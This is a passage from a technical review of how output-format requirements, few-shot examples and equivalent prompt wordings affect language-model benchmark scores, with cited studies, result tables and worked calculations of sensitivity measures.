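Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found much larger losses. GPT-4o-mini answered 100 difficult mathematics problems in four ways:

| What the model had to produce | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Free text with reasoning | 60% | 752 |
| Any valid JSON | 51% | 436 |
| JSON with a long list of fields | 34% | 852 |
| A forced function call | 10% | 328 |

The 9-point drop when any valid JSON was acceptable could be due to chance. The long list of fields took 1,774 characters to describe and required the model to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list common mistakes and check every step. In a forced function call, the model can only fill in the function's inputs, and it did so without writing out any reasoning.

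The long instruction requires extra content as well as a format, so Fan also asked for the same content in prose. Over three runs, GPT-4o-mini averaged 62.3% with free reasoning, 53.7% with the detailed prose and 34.3% with the JSON. The extra content therefore lowered the average by about 9 points, and the JSON format lowered it by about 19 more.

Fan's explanation is that keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and fields uses some of a model's limited capacity, leaving less for reasoning. A model with capacity to spare should therefore lose little or nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, scored 88.7% with the long JSON format and 89.3% in free text.

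Claude Haiku 4.5 lost accuracy mainly because it ran out of tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the long format cut its accuracy from 88.7% to 52.5%, and 49% of its responses hit the limit. Raising the limit to 8,192 brought accuracy back up to 84.0%. This largely explains why Lee and colleagues, who allowed 8,192 tokens and required only two fields, found no drop in performance for the same model.

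The token limit cannot explain GPT-4o-mini's loss, because none of its responses reached the limit and those in the long format were longer than the free ones. "Capacity" is harder to assess as an explanation because Fan has no direct measure of it. Sonnet and Haiku were about equally accurate in free text, yet only Haiku did worse with the long format. Fan points out that Sonnet solved the same problems with far fewer tokens, which suggests that capacity may matter. But the long format also sets the order of the work and adds text that doesn't advance the solution, and these effects could be enough to cause the errors.

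The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Fan did not test formats enforced token by token, so the results can't show that the decoder matters more than Lee and colleagues believe. In both studies, letting the model reason first recovered most of the lost performance. Fan also found that longer formats lowered scores more. GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3% with a reasoning field and an answer field, 47.1% with a list of steps and 36.3% with the full list of fields. Lee and colleagues' averages therefore probably understate how much an elaborate format lowers performance.

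GPT-4o's accuracy was just 17.0% with Fan's shortest format, which asked only for `{"answer": <number>}`. Adding a reasoning field before the answer raised it to 58.7%, slightly above the model's free-text score. So the best format for a reasoning test has few fields but includes one where the model can reason before it answers.

### Which models still lose points

The evidence that a required format lowers performance is clearest for small and medium-sized open models that answer without a thinking phase, and the problem has continued into the 2026 generation. Nguyen and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 models to join the last letters of eight names, with blocking in every case. The 9B model scored 62.7% when it reasoned inside JSON and 70.5% when it reasoned in prose first. The gap was smaller for the 27B model, which scored 81.1% and 83.9% respectively.

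Recent closed models do better. Without blocking, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher on average with Lee and colleagues' formats than in free text. The older GPT-5 nano scored 5.2 points lower.

Fan suspects that strong models seem unaffected by a required format only because the questions are too easy for them. On 133 problems from the AIME mathematics contest, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON. If the format made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence. With extended thinking, the JSON score rose to 94.7%.

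Evidence from later in 2026 is mixed and less direct. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used requests with no right answer, such as "Name a tree." Asking for JSON made the answers more conventional on average, though only six of the 44 models showed a clear change individually. The change was largest in the models with the most distinctive answers, while the most conventional models did not change. A format can therefore affect which answer a model chooses even when no answer is wrong, but this result doesn't show whether it makes a model worse at mathematics.

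A carefully designed format can also work well. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system for logic problems that uses a fairly complex JSON format, in which every part begins with a free-text reasoning field. The system's accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step reasoning on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others.

A tester who needs only a final letter or number can avoid most of this loss by letting the model reason in prose and put its answer on the last line. If another program requires JSON, the tester should run a few hundred questions with and without the JSON requirement on every model in the comparison. A format that lowers one model's score by 7 points and leaves another's unchanged can reverse their ranking, and in that case all the models should answer in two steps.

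## Examples in the prompt

A tester can put solved examples before the question for the model to imitate, instead of describing a format. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and a prompt without examples zero-shot. These examples go to the model under test, unlike the transcripts that Bloom gives to its tester. An example can show the form of the answer, what the task means and how to solve it, and it usually conveys all three even when the tester only wants to show the form.

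### One question, three prompts

Suppose a question about working days comes with no example and no format instruction:

> How many working days (Monday to Friday) are there from a Thursday to the following Wednesday?

The answer is 5 if both end days count and 4 if only one does, and the model may write it as a digit, a word or part of a sentence. A format template settles how to write it:

> How many working days (Monday to Friday) are there from a Thursday to the following Wednesday? Reason first. Then end with one line in the form "Answer: <whole number>".

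The template has a placeholder where the answer goes, so it can't hint at a number. The main risk is that a model copies the angle brackets, which a program can remove. But the template doesn't settle whether both end days count. Two solved examples do:

> From Monday to Wednesday of the same week: the days are Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Answer: 3
>
> From Friday to the following Monday: the days are Friday and Monday. Answer: 2
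>
> From Thursday to the following Wednesday:

Now the answer is clearly 5. But the examples also show a method, listing the days, and a model may copy it even for a span of ten weeks, where it is slow and error-prone. The examples therefore spoil a test of whether the model can find a good method. The sentence "Count both the first and the last day" would have made the meaning clear without suggesting a method.

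### The early findings

Few-shot prompting became popular with GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues presented in 2020. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) quotes one of their main findings, that performance improved with model size and improved faster when the prompt contained examples. GPT-3's developers had not yet trained it to follow instructions, so examples were often the most practical way to explain a task.

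Examples in the prompt also biased models' answers. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) summarizes three biases that Zhao and colleagues described in 2021. Models tended to favour the label that most examples had, the label of the last few examples, and words common in their training text. Zhao and colleagues measured the combined bias by giving the model a question with no content, such as "N/A".

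Suppose a model that classifies reviews is given "N/A" in place of a review and assigns 0.7 to positive and 0.3 to negative. For a real review, it assigns 0.6 to positive and 0.4 to negative. A simple correction divides each label's probability for the review by the same label's probability for "N/A", which gives 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 for positive and 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33 for negative. The corrected answer is "negative", because the review raised the probability of that label from 0.3 to 0.4.

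Also in 2021, Yao Lu and colleagues found that reordering the same examples could change a model's predictions substantially. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that giving the examples wrong labels often did little harm. This suggested that models learned the possible labels and the style of the inputs from the examples, more than the rule that connects inputs to labels.

That result covers only classification, as Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, cite later work in which larger models learned a new rule from changed labels. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that a wrong label in an example is harmless.

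### Reasoning models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on an early open reasoning model, reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance. It advises users to describe the problem and specify the output format instead, but gives no figures with this advice.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, ran a controlled comparison on five small and medium-sized reasoning models. For each question, a program searched a set of 114,000 solved problems and put the most similar ones in the prompt, along with their full reasoning. On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, the losses were 1% to 5% with one example and 4% to 8% with three.

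Wang and colleagues attribute the losses partly to models copying from problems that only look similar, but one of their illustrations is weak. The task was to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. After an example about splitting the same digits into two groups, the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. Wang and colleagues call this a misapplied shortcut, but the conclusion is correct, because the digits add up to 36 and the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11, so each must be 18.

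A seating problem is better evidence. Its rule was that no occupied chair could have both neighbouring chairs occupied. The solved example in the prompt had a stricter rule, that no two adjacent chairs could be occupied, and the model applied that rule to the new problem.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, came to the opposite conclusion. They tested a 32B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, and it solved 10.0% of the AIME 2024 problems without examples, 56.7% with one and 43.3% with five. However, their scores without examples are suspiciously low. The 7B model from the same series scored 6.7%, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 42.0% for it on AIME 2025.

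The likely cause is the baseline prompt, which contained only "Question:", the problem and "Answer:", with the temperature at zero. Without examples, the 32B model produced an average of 414 reflections such as "Wait" per problem, so it was probably stuck in loops. With five examples, the average fell to 2.6. The examples helped in a bad setup, but this doesn't show that they would improve a good one.

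Other results mostly show small losses or no effect:

- On the MATH500 benchmark, *Thinking with Nothinking Calibration* (2025) found no gain for the same 7B model, however many examples the prompt contained.
- In *LogiNumSynth* (2025), six models solved hard problems that combine logic and arithmetic, with zero to five examples. There was no consistent trend.
- In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning about altered versions of the real world, an updated DeepSeek-R1 fell from a perfect score to between 88% and 98%.
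- GPT-5 had to predict which of two research ideas would work better in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026). Three examples changed its accuracy by less than a point at every level of reasoning effort.

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ, improved steadily as the number of worked examples grew. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, and its thinking became 24% shorter. This comparison starts at 16 examples, so it can't show whether 16 were better than none. Even so, these results make "consistently" too strong. A few worked examples seldom help a reasoning model with a task it already understands, and very similar ones can do real harm, but a large number may help.

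### Whether examples mainly help extraction

Cheng and colleagues argue that worked examples in mathematics mainly help recent models put the answer in the expected format. They tested open models that follow instructions but mostly have no separate thinking phase. The prompt asked for the answer in a LaTeX box, but the usual grading program for GSM8K took the last number in the response.

Examples raised scores under this program because they led models to end with the answer. When the researchers replaced the questions and reasoning in the examples with "xxx" but kept the closing phrase "So the answer is", some of the benefit remained. When they replaced that phrase too, scores fell to the level without examples.

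With the corrected program, most recent models did at least as well without examples as with them. Some weak or old models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, still did significantly better with examples, which apparently improved their reasoning itself.

Even for making answers easy to extract, an instruction works better than an example. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B one GSM8K example that ended with "####" and the answer. A program that looked for this marker scored the model at 3.0%. When the researchers prompted the model to return only its final number, the score was 86.9%, so the model had usually solved the problem without copying the marker. Adding a format instruction to the single example raised the program's score to 83.3%, while sixteen examples without the instruction reached only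 81.1%. Examples also leave most of the format tax in place, according to Lee and colleagues.

Examples that show what a task means can still do more than help extraction. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment with 76.8% accuracy without examples and 91.3% with 30. A model can easily write a valid label that is still wrong if the prompt doesn't show where the reviewers drew the line between four stars and five.

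*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) supports the same point with a much stronger model. Models had to track positions in a network of fruit words and name the word two steps to the right. With reasoning turned off, GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 examples, substantially more than with none. Better formatting is unlikely to explain the gain, because the system prompt already told the model to reply with exactly one word from a list.

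### How examples distort a measurement

A model may copy features of the examples that have nothing to do with the task. Qiu and colleagues gave models 32 correctly labelled film reviews, then replaced some of them with correctly labelled reviews that used negation, such as "I can't say … that this film is wonderful" (labelled negative). Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the level without examples. They attribute this to the negated examples making reversals of meaning seem like part of the task.

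A tester can check for copying by changing one irrelevant feature of the examples while keeping every answer correct. In the working-days prompt, the examples could use a formula to count the days instead of listing them. If the score changes, it depends partly on the method used in the examples.

Examples can also bias the answer. If three of four multiple-choice examples have the answer B, or if the last one does, a model may choose B more often. The tester should use each answer letter equally often and rotate the examples so that each comes last once. If a model chooses B for the "N/A" question much more often with the examples than without them, the examples have introduced a bias. The tester should then fix the examples instead of adjusting the model's probabilities, because the adjusted answer may not be the one the model would give.

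Answers can change between rotations for reasons other than the order. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), one reasoning model gave the same final number on only half the prompts when the researchers used a different graphics processor. The tester should therefore rerun one order unchanged. If 5% of answers change on the rerun and 12% change after a rotation, the order probably accounts for only about 7 percentage points.

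Examples in a prompt can change which questions a model gets wrong even when they barely change its score. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 of 1,319 GSM8K questions wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 questions were wrong both times. A list of the questions that the model can't solve would therefore have depended heavily on whether the prompt included examples.

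Examples can also distort responses by narrowing their range. When Ge and colleagues included five examples, the correct responses clustered around 100 tokens, which they attribute to imitation of the examples. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a similar effect in a small model with deliberately restricted training. Worked examples made its responses shorter and more like the examples, but improved its performance only modestly on primary-school problems and not at all on harder ones.

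To detect this narrowing, a tester can sample each question ten times with and without examples, then compare the lengths and methods of the responses. But examples also make the prompt longer, and *Reasoning Shift* (2026) examines how added context can itself shorten a model's reasoning. A third version should therefore replace the examples with placeholder text of the same length. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar control by replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX". Qwen2.5-72B did about as well as before, so it was probably making little use of the examples' content.

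Examples help some models and harm others, which is the most serious problem for a leaderboard. Pushkin and colleagues tested three models on GSM8K, drawing the examples at random and averaging over ten runs. These figures come from prompted extraction, so they don't depend on whether a model copied the "####" marker. "Own examples" are solutions the model itself had written.

| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Eight dataset examples | Eight own examples |
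|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 73.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 86.4 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 75.8 |

Mathstral leads Llama by 16.5 points without examples but trails it by 6.8 with eight examples from the dataset. The dataset's terse style is the likely cause, since Mathstral is trained for mathematics and its score barely fell when the examples were in its own style. Llama sometimes answered before working through the problem. Telling it to think step by step helped it slightly more than the examples did and didn't make the other two models do worse.

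A tester can measure this effect on each model as

help = accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples

Adding examples to the prompt lowered Mathstral's score by 10.8 points and raised Llama's by 12.5. When the effects differ this much, the tester should publish the scores both with and without examples, because the ranking of the models changes with the prompt.

### When to include examples

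For a current model that follows instructions, the best default is a clear description of the task and a format template, with no solved examples. The steady gains in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* are the best argument against this default, since a test without examples may understate what a model can do after studying many of them. A tester who wants to measure that should run a separate test with many examples, because its results depend on both how well the model solves problems and how well it uses worked solutions.

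Solved examples are worth including when the categories are hard to define in words, as with the five levels of sentiment. But 30 example reviews may also teach the model the habits of one group of reviewers, so that the score partly measures how well the model imitates them. Before adding them, the tester should try to write down the boundary between levels, for instance "Five stars means the reviewer mentions no fault". If a written definition brings most of the improvement that the examples would, it is the better choice because people can read and dispute it.

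Examples are essential when a test measures how well a model learns from them, as in the fruit-word task. But the model may find a shortcut, such as ruling out words the examples have already used. To check for this, the researchers compared the original task with a shuffled version and found that ruling out words could not alone explain the closed models' gains.

Base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, often need examples too. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did substantially worse on difficult tasks without them. But the quality and length of the examples changed scores substantially, and on harder problems examples could limit how long a model reasoned. Some base models, including Qwen3.5-35B, could solve difficult tasks without examples when given many attempts. The team chose examples that worked well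 across several models, which is fairer than tuning them to one.

The case for giving examples to small or old instruction-following models is weaker. Cheng and colleagues' results justify examples when a tester is running Llama 2 7B alone and wants its best performance. In a comparison with stronger models, the same examples could lower the stronger models' scores, so testers should also run every model without them.

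A tester who uses examples should choose them and their order before seeing any scores, keep them out of the test set, and check the prompt's layout. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added stray characters, such as spaces and quotation marks, at the beginning and end of prompts. Performance fell most on prompts with examples, by up to 27.34%.

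## How much equivalent wordings change a score

Equivalent wordings are prompts that differ in phrasing or layout but have the same correct answer. If a model answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, its score depends partly on wording that the tester may have chosen without much thought. Researchers agree that this happens, but their estimates of the effect range from less than a point to about 75 points. The studies differ in what they count as an equivalent wording, how they check the answers and what they measure.

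### Which wordings are equivalent

Romanou and colleagues count a change as equivalent if it leaves the correct answer the same and removes no information needed to reach it. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) express the same idea as a test of whether a reader who never saw the original would reach the same answer from the new wording alone.

One of their problems concerns four books. The first is 31 mm thick, the second is 50 mm, the third is 5 mm thinner than the second, and the fourth is twice as thick as the first. Their total thickness is 188 mm. Four ways of changing this problem show where the definition becomes difficult to apply.

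One rewording adds a persona by addressing the reader as an artist whose bookshelf is part of a display. It keeps all the numbers, so the answer is still 188 mm and the wordings are equivalent. In a request for advice, however, a persona can change what a good answer is. For example, a doctor who asks about a drug dose may need a different answer from a patient who asks the same question.

Replacing "30 minutes" with "half an hour" is a safe **unit conversion**, but replacing "8 days" with "72 hours" is an error, because 8 days is 192 hours. Even a correct conversion can cause problems. If the whole book problem is in centimetres, the answer becomes 18.8, and a program that checks for 188 will reject it. If only the first book is in centimetres, the answer is still 188 mm, but the model has to do an extra step. The definition allows this, although it makes the question slightly harder. Thakur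 and colleagues list unit conversions among their possible rewordings but didn't include any in their experiments.

A typo like "thikness" is harmless, but one that turns 31 into 13 changes the answer. Romanou and colleagues kept typos out of equations and had a judge model check 2,400 altered questions, of which only five had lost necessary information. Code is a harder case because models may copy the typos into their answers. In HumanEval, a benchmark where the model completes a Python function, models copied damaged words from the prompt and produced lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which can't run. Damaged words cut Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. This drop reflects a failure to repair bad input and is poor evidence that the model can't program.

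**A question split into sub-questions.** Thakur and colleagues reword a problem as several small questions followed by the original one. The new version should be equivalent, and perhaps easier, as long as it keeps the facts. But their printed example, which is abridged, begins "How much less thick is the third book than the second book?", and the original problem states that difference, 5 mm. The model Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information, which the paper counts as wrong. If the full rewording never gives the 5 mm, the problem can't be solved and Phi-4's reply was right.

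*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a stricter definition that would exclude some of these cases. It requires equivalent prompts to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method, so changing the option labels from letters to numbers would count as more than a rewording.

Other researchers define equivalence much more loosely. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions and called them all semantically equivalent. Some variants add long unrelated background, which doesn't change the correct answer. Others add vague terms such as "roughly", which may change which answers are correct. For example, if someone asks roughly how thick the four books are, 190 mm is a good answer.

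A tester needs the strict definition to find out whether phrasing alone changes a score, but the looser ones suit tests of how a model handles untidy requests.

### Formatting in early models

The best-known figure in this field, 76 points, comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023). They changed only the layout of prompts: capital letters, spaces, the punctuation between a label and its text, and the numbering style. They tested Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 tasks in which the model had to choose a category or an option. Their main measure was the spread, the accuracy in the best format minus the accuracy in the worst.

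For LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy on one task varied by as much as 76 points between equivalent formats. The spread was typically much smaller, with a median of 7.5 points across ten random formats. In an extreme example, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. A model that didn't know the answers and guessed at random among the task's four categories would have scored about 25%, so 4.3% suggests that the format pushed the model strongly toward the wrong categories.

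The best format for one model was often not the best for another. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was about a 14% chance that it would lose by at least 2 points in another. In 76% of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant.

The scoring method also affected how much layout changes moved accuracy. Usually, a program picked the valid answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, without having the model write one. With this method, 11% of single layout changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points. When a program instead checked whether the model's response began with the expected answer, 24% did.

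The spread also tends to grow with the number of formats tested, because each new format may score higher or lower than all the earlier ones. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Spreads from studies that tested different numbers of wordings are therefore not directly comparable.

### Measuring prompt sensitivity

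The same answers can look stable or unstable depending on the measure. Suppose a model answers four questions in four equivalent wordings, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
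| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 56.25% |

The four accuracies have a spread of 25 points and a standard deviation of 10.8 points. Both figures describe how much a whole test score changes with the wording.

Thakur and colleagues measure a worst-to-best gap question by question. The model gets only question A right in every wording, so its worst-case accuracy is 25%. It gets A, B and C right in at least one wording, so its best-case accuracy is 75%. The gap is 50 points, twice the spread. It always equals the share of questions whose result changes between wordings, here B and C.

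Romanou and colleagues divide the variance of the results into two parts. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings in which the model answers question i correctly, and p̄ the average of these shares. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The left side is the total variance. The first term on the right is the variance between questions, which arises because some are harder than others. The last term is the variance within questions, which arises because some results change with the wording. In the table, p̄ is 0.5625, so the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 ≈ 0.246. The variances within questions are 0 for A, 0.1875 for B, 0.25 for C and 0 for D, which average about 0.109. The wording therefore accounts for 0.109/0.246, or 44%, of the variance. Romanou and colleagues call this share brittleness.

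A model can lose few points even when its brittleness, the share of variance that is within questions, is high. If it answers each question correctly in 99% of wordings, its accuracy is 99%, but no question is harder than another, so all of the variance is within questions and its brittleness is 100%.

All these measures don't count changes from one wrong answer to another. The model could answer question D with the same wrong number four times or with four different ones, and its scores would be the same. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes this objection to accuracy-based measures, and also describes POSIX, an index that compares the responses themselves. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of wordings that produce the most common answer. If the model answers D with 12, 12, 15 and 20, all of them wrong, its consistency is 50% and its accuracy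 is zero.

*Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) notes that results can also change when the wording stays the same. Kassis compared two system prompts three times on the same 280 questions and got differences of 1.8, 0.0 and 0.4 percentage points.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separate the effect of wording from a judge model's inconsistency on identical prompts by giving the model each of two wordings twice. They subtract how often its answers agree across wordings from how often they agree on exact repeats. If a model is very inconsistent, this difference can be misleadingly small because agreement on repeats is already low. They therefore don't interpret results where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

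When a tester wants to study one particular change, it also helps to compare its effect with that of ordinary paraphrases. *Compared to What?* (2026) altered the style of medical questions and compared the effects with those of both exact repeats and ordinary paraphrases. Some effects were larger than the noise between repeats but no larger than the effect of paraphrasing. Without the paraphrases, the researchers could have mistaken general sensitivity to wording for a response to the change in style.

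### Sensitivity caused by the checker

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most reported sensitivity to wording comes from checkers that miss correct answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The multiple-choice templates labelled the options in different ways, such as "[A]" or "Option 1". Some asked for a reply such as "I have chosen option B", while others ended with "Response:".

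They scored the multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of the options, as Sclar and colleagues did. Then they had a judge model read the written responses. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the probability method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its average was about 90% and the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judged scores. This must be a mistake, because 12 scores with that range have a standard deviation of at least 3.5.)

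The templates probably caused problems because they changed what a natural reply looks like. If a prompt leads the model to begin with "I have chosen", the probability that it will begin with "B" is weak evidence of which option it would choose. The wording of the options can affect scores in a similar way. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each option by its most probable paraphrase, which narrowed the score gaps it studied by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC.

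Hua and colleagues also measured whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For K models, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (K(K² − 1))

If two adjacent models in a ranking of four swap places, each moves by one rank, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The table gives the average ρ over all pairs of templates, with the same models in both columns.

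| Benchmark | Models | Usual checker | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

ARC-Challenge shows the largest improvement. On GPQA Diamond, the order of the four models still depended heavily on the template after the judge replaced the usual method. Hua and colleagues emphasize a higher correlation for GPQA, 0.90, but it includes three closed models. The closed models probably rank above the small open models in nearly every template, which raises the correlation without making the order of the open models any more stable.

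The MATH result is evidence that a judge model isn't essential. Its usual checker was a program that recognizes equivalent expressions using algebra software, and the rankings were just as stable. The program for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, instead counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the key is "50 years". Whether the checker accepts every correct answer matters more than whether it is a model or a program. A judge can also be sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording the judge's instructions changed verdicts on all four of their tasks.

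Older models' scores also varied less with the judge. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. Some early reports of extreme sensitivity may therefore also have been caused by checking errors, although these results don't show how many.

But an average score can stay stable while many individual results change. Hua and colleagues had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, in all 12 templates. On 73% of questions, the answer was right in every template or wrong in every template, which they take as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. Still, correctness changed at least once on the remaining 27%. That share was 12% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 48% for GPQA Diamond.

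Gemma-2's judged accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely moved between templates, yet 14% of the ARC questions that people graded got different results under different templates. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, as they did for Llama 3.1 8B when Cheng and colleagues added examples to the prompt.

### Losses in newer models

Romanou and colleagues tested stronger models and found that scores still fell. They altered six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways: damaging words or the spaces between them, adding stray characters at both ends, adding text such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and paraphrasing the question. The table shows the points lost to the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks, with no examples in the prompt.

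| Model | Damaged text | Stray characters | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures are higher than a typical loss because they come from the most harmful change. Claude's score fell 6.5 points when a program inserted random runs of spaces into the text, but only 0.2 points when it put spaces around the punctuation.

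The damage was also heavy. The spacing program had a 10% chance of inserting up to ten spaces after each character, and the typo program had a 50% chance of altering each word. People can usually still read such text, but few users write like this, so the results are closer to a stress test than to an estimate of how everyday typos affect scores.

Checking errors probably explain much of the loss from stray characters in small models. The checking program accepted only a letter inside a special answer tag. With examples in the prompt and quotation marks at both ends, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%. Random guessing among four or five options would score at least 20%, so the model must often have given an answer that the program couldn't read.

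Failed answer extraction doesn't explain Claude's loss of accuracy. In a separate analysis, Romanou and colleagues left out every question where the program failed to extract an answer. Typos, missing common words and extra spaces still lowered Claude's accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%. When Claude reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.6%, a loss only 0.4 points smaller.

GPT-5's result is harder to interpret. It lost 5.7 points from paraphrasing, but the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.7 to 12.4) because the effect varied greatly between benchmarks. It also lost 3.7 points when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation, so the drop in score wasn't specific to rewording. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and Romanou and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on how well it copes with altered prompts.

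Other recent evidence on paraphrasing is mostly reassuring, though it comes from behavioural tests that have no ordinary answer key. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable shift in four models across 262 paraphrased prompts. In *PersistBench* (2026), paraphrasing changed one failure rate from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini change amounts to four responses out of 50.

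Romanou and colleagues also report that a single alteration changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open models, all from the Qwen and Llama families, and counts any change in the order. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B were less than 2 points apart on the original questions, so a small change in either score could easily reverse their order.

The rank correlations are more informative. In a ranking of six models, swapping one pair of neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94, and swapping two separate pairs gives 0.89. Paraphrasing gave average correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, so it typically changed the ranking a little more than two such swaps would. Adding blank lines at both ends changed it much more, giving a correlation of 0.63.

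By the study's variance measure, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Both figures are upper limits because each prompt ran only once, so random variation was counted as an effect of wording. The shares also depend on how the prompts were altered, and harsher alterations would raise them.

### The worst case and the best case

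The largest estimate comes from Thakur and colleagues. They tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard. One language model rewrote each problem, a second discarded any version whose answer had changed, and a third judged the responses. About 20 rewordings per problem remained on average, although another passage in the paper gives roughly 13. The worst-to-best gap averaged 74.7 points. These are four of the results on GSM8K:

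| Model | Right in every wording | Right in the original | Right in at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0 | 94.8 | 99.0 |
| Phi-4 | 38.2 | 93.4 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 82.6 | 97.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.8 | 48.4 | 91.2 |

A drop from 94.8% to 38.0% looks like strong evidence that rewording does harm. But suppose a model is right 95% of the time, independently on each wording, and that no wording is harder than any other. The probability that it answers the original and 20 rewordings correctly is

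0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34

The model would almost certainly be right at least once, so its worst-to-best gap would be about 66 points, even though its accuracy in every wording is 95%. With only five wordings, the gap would be about 23 points, since 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

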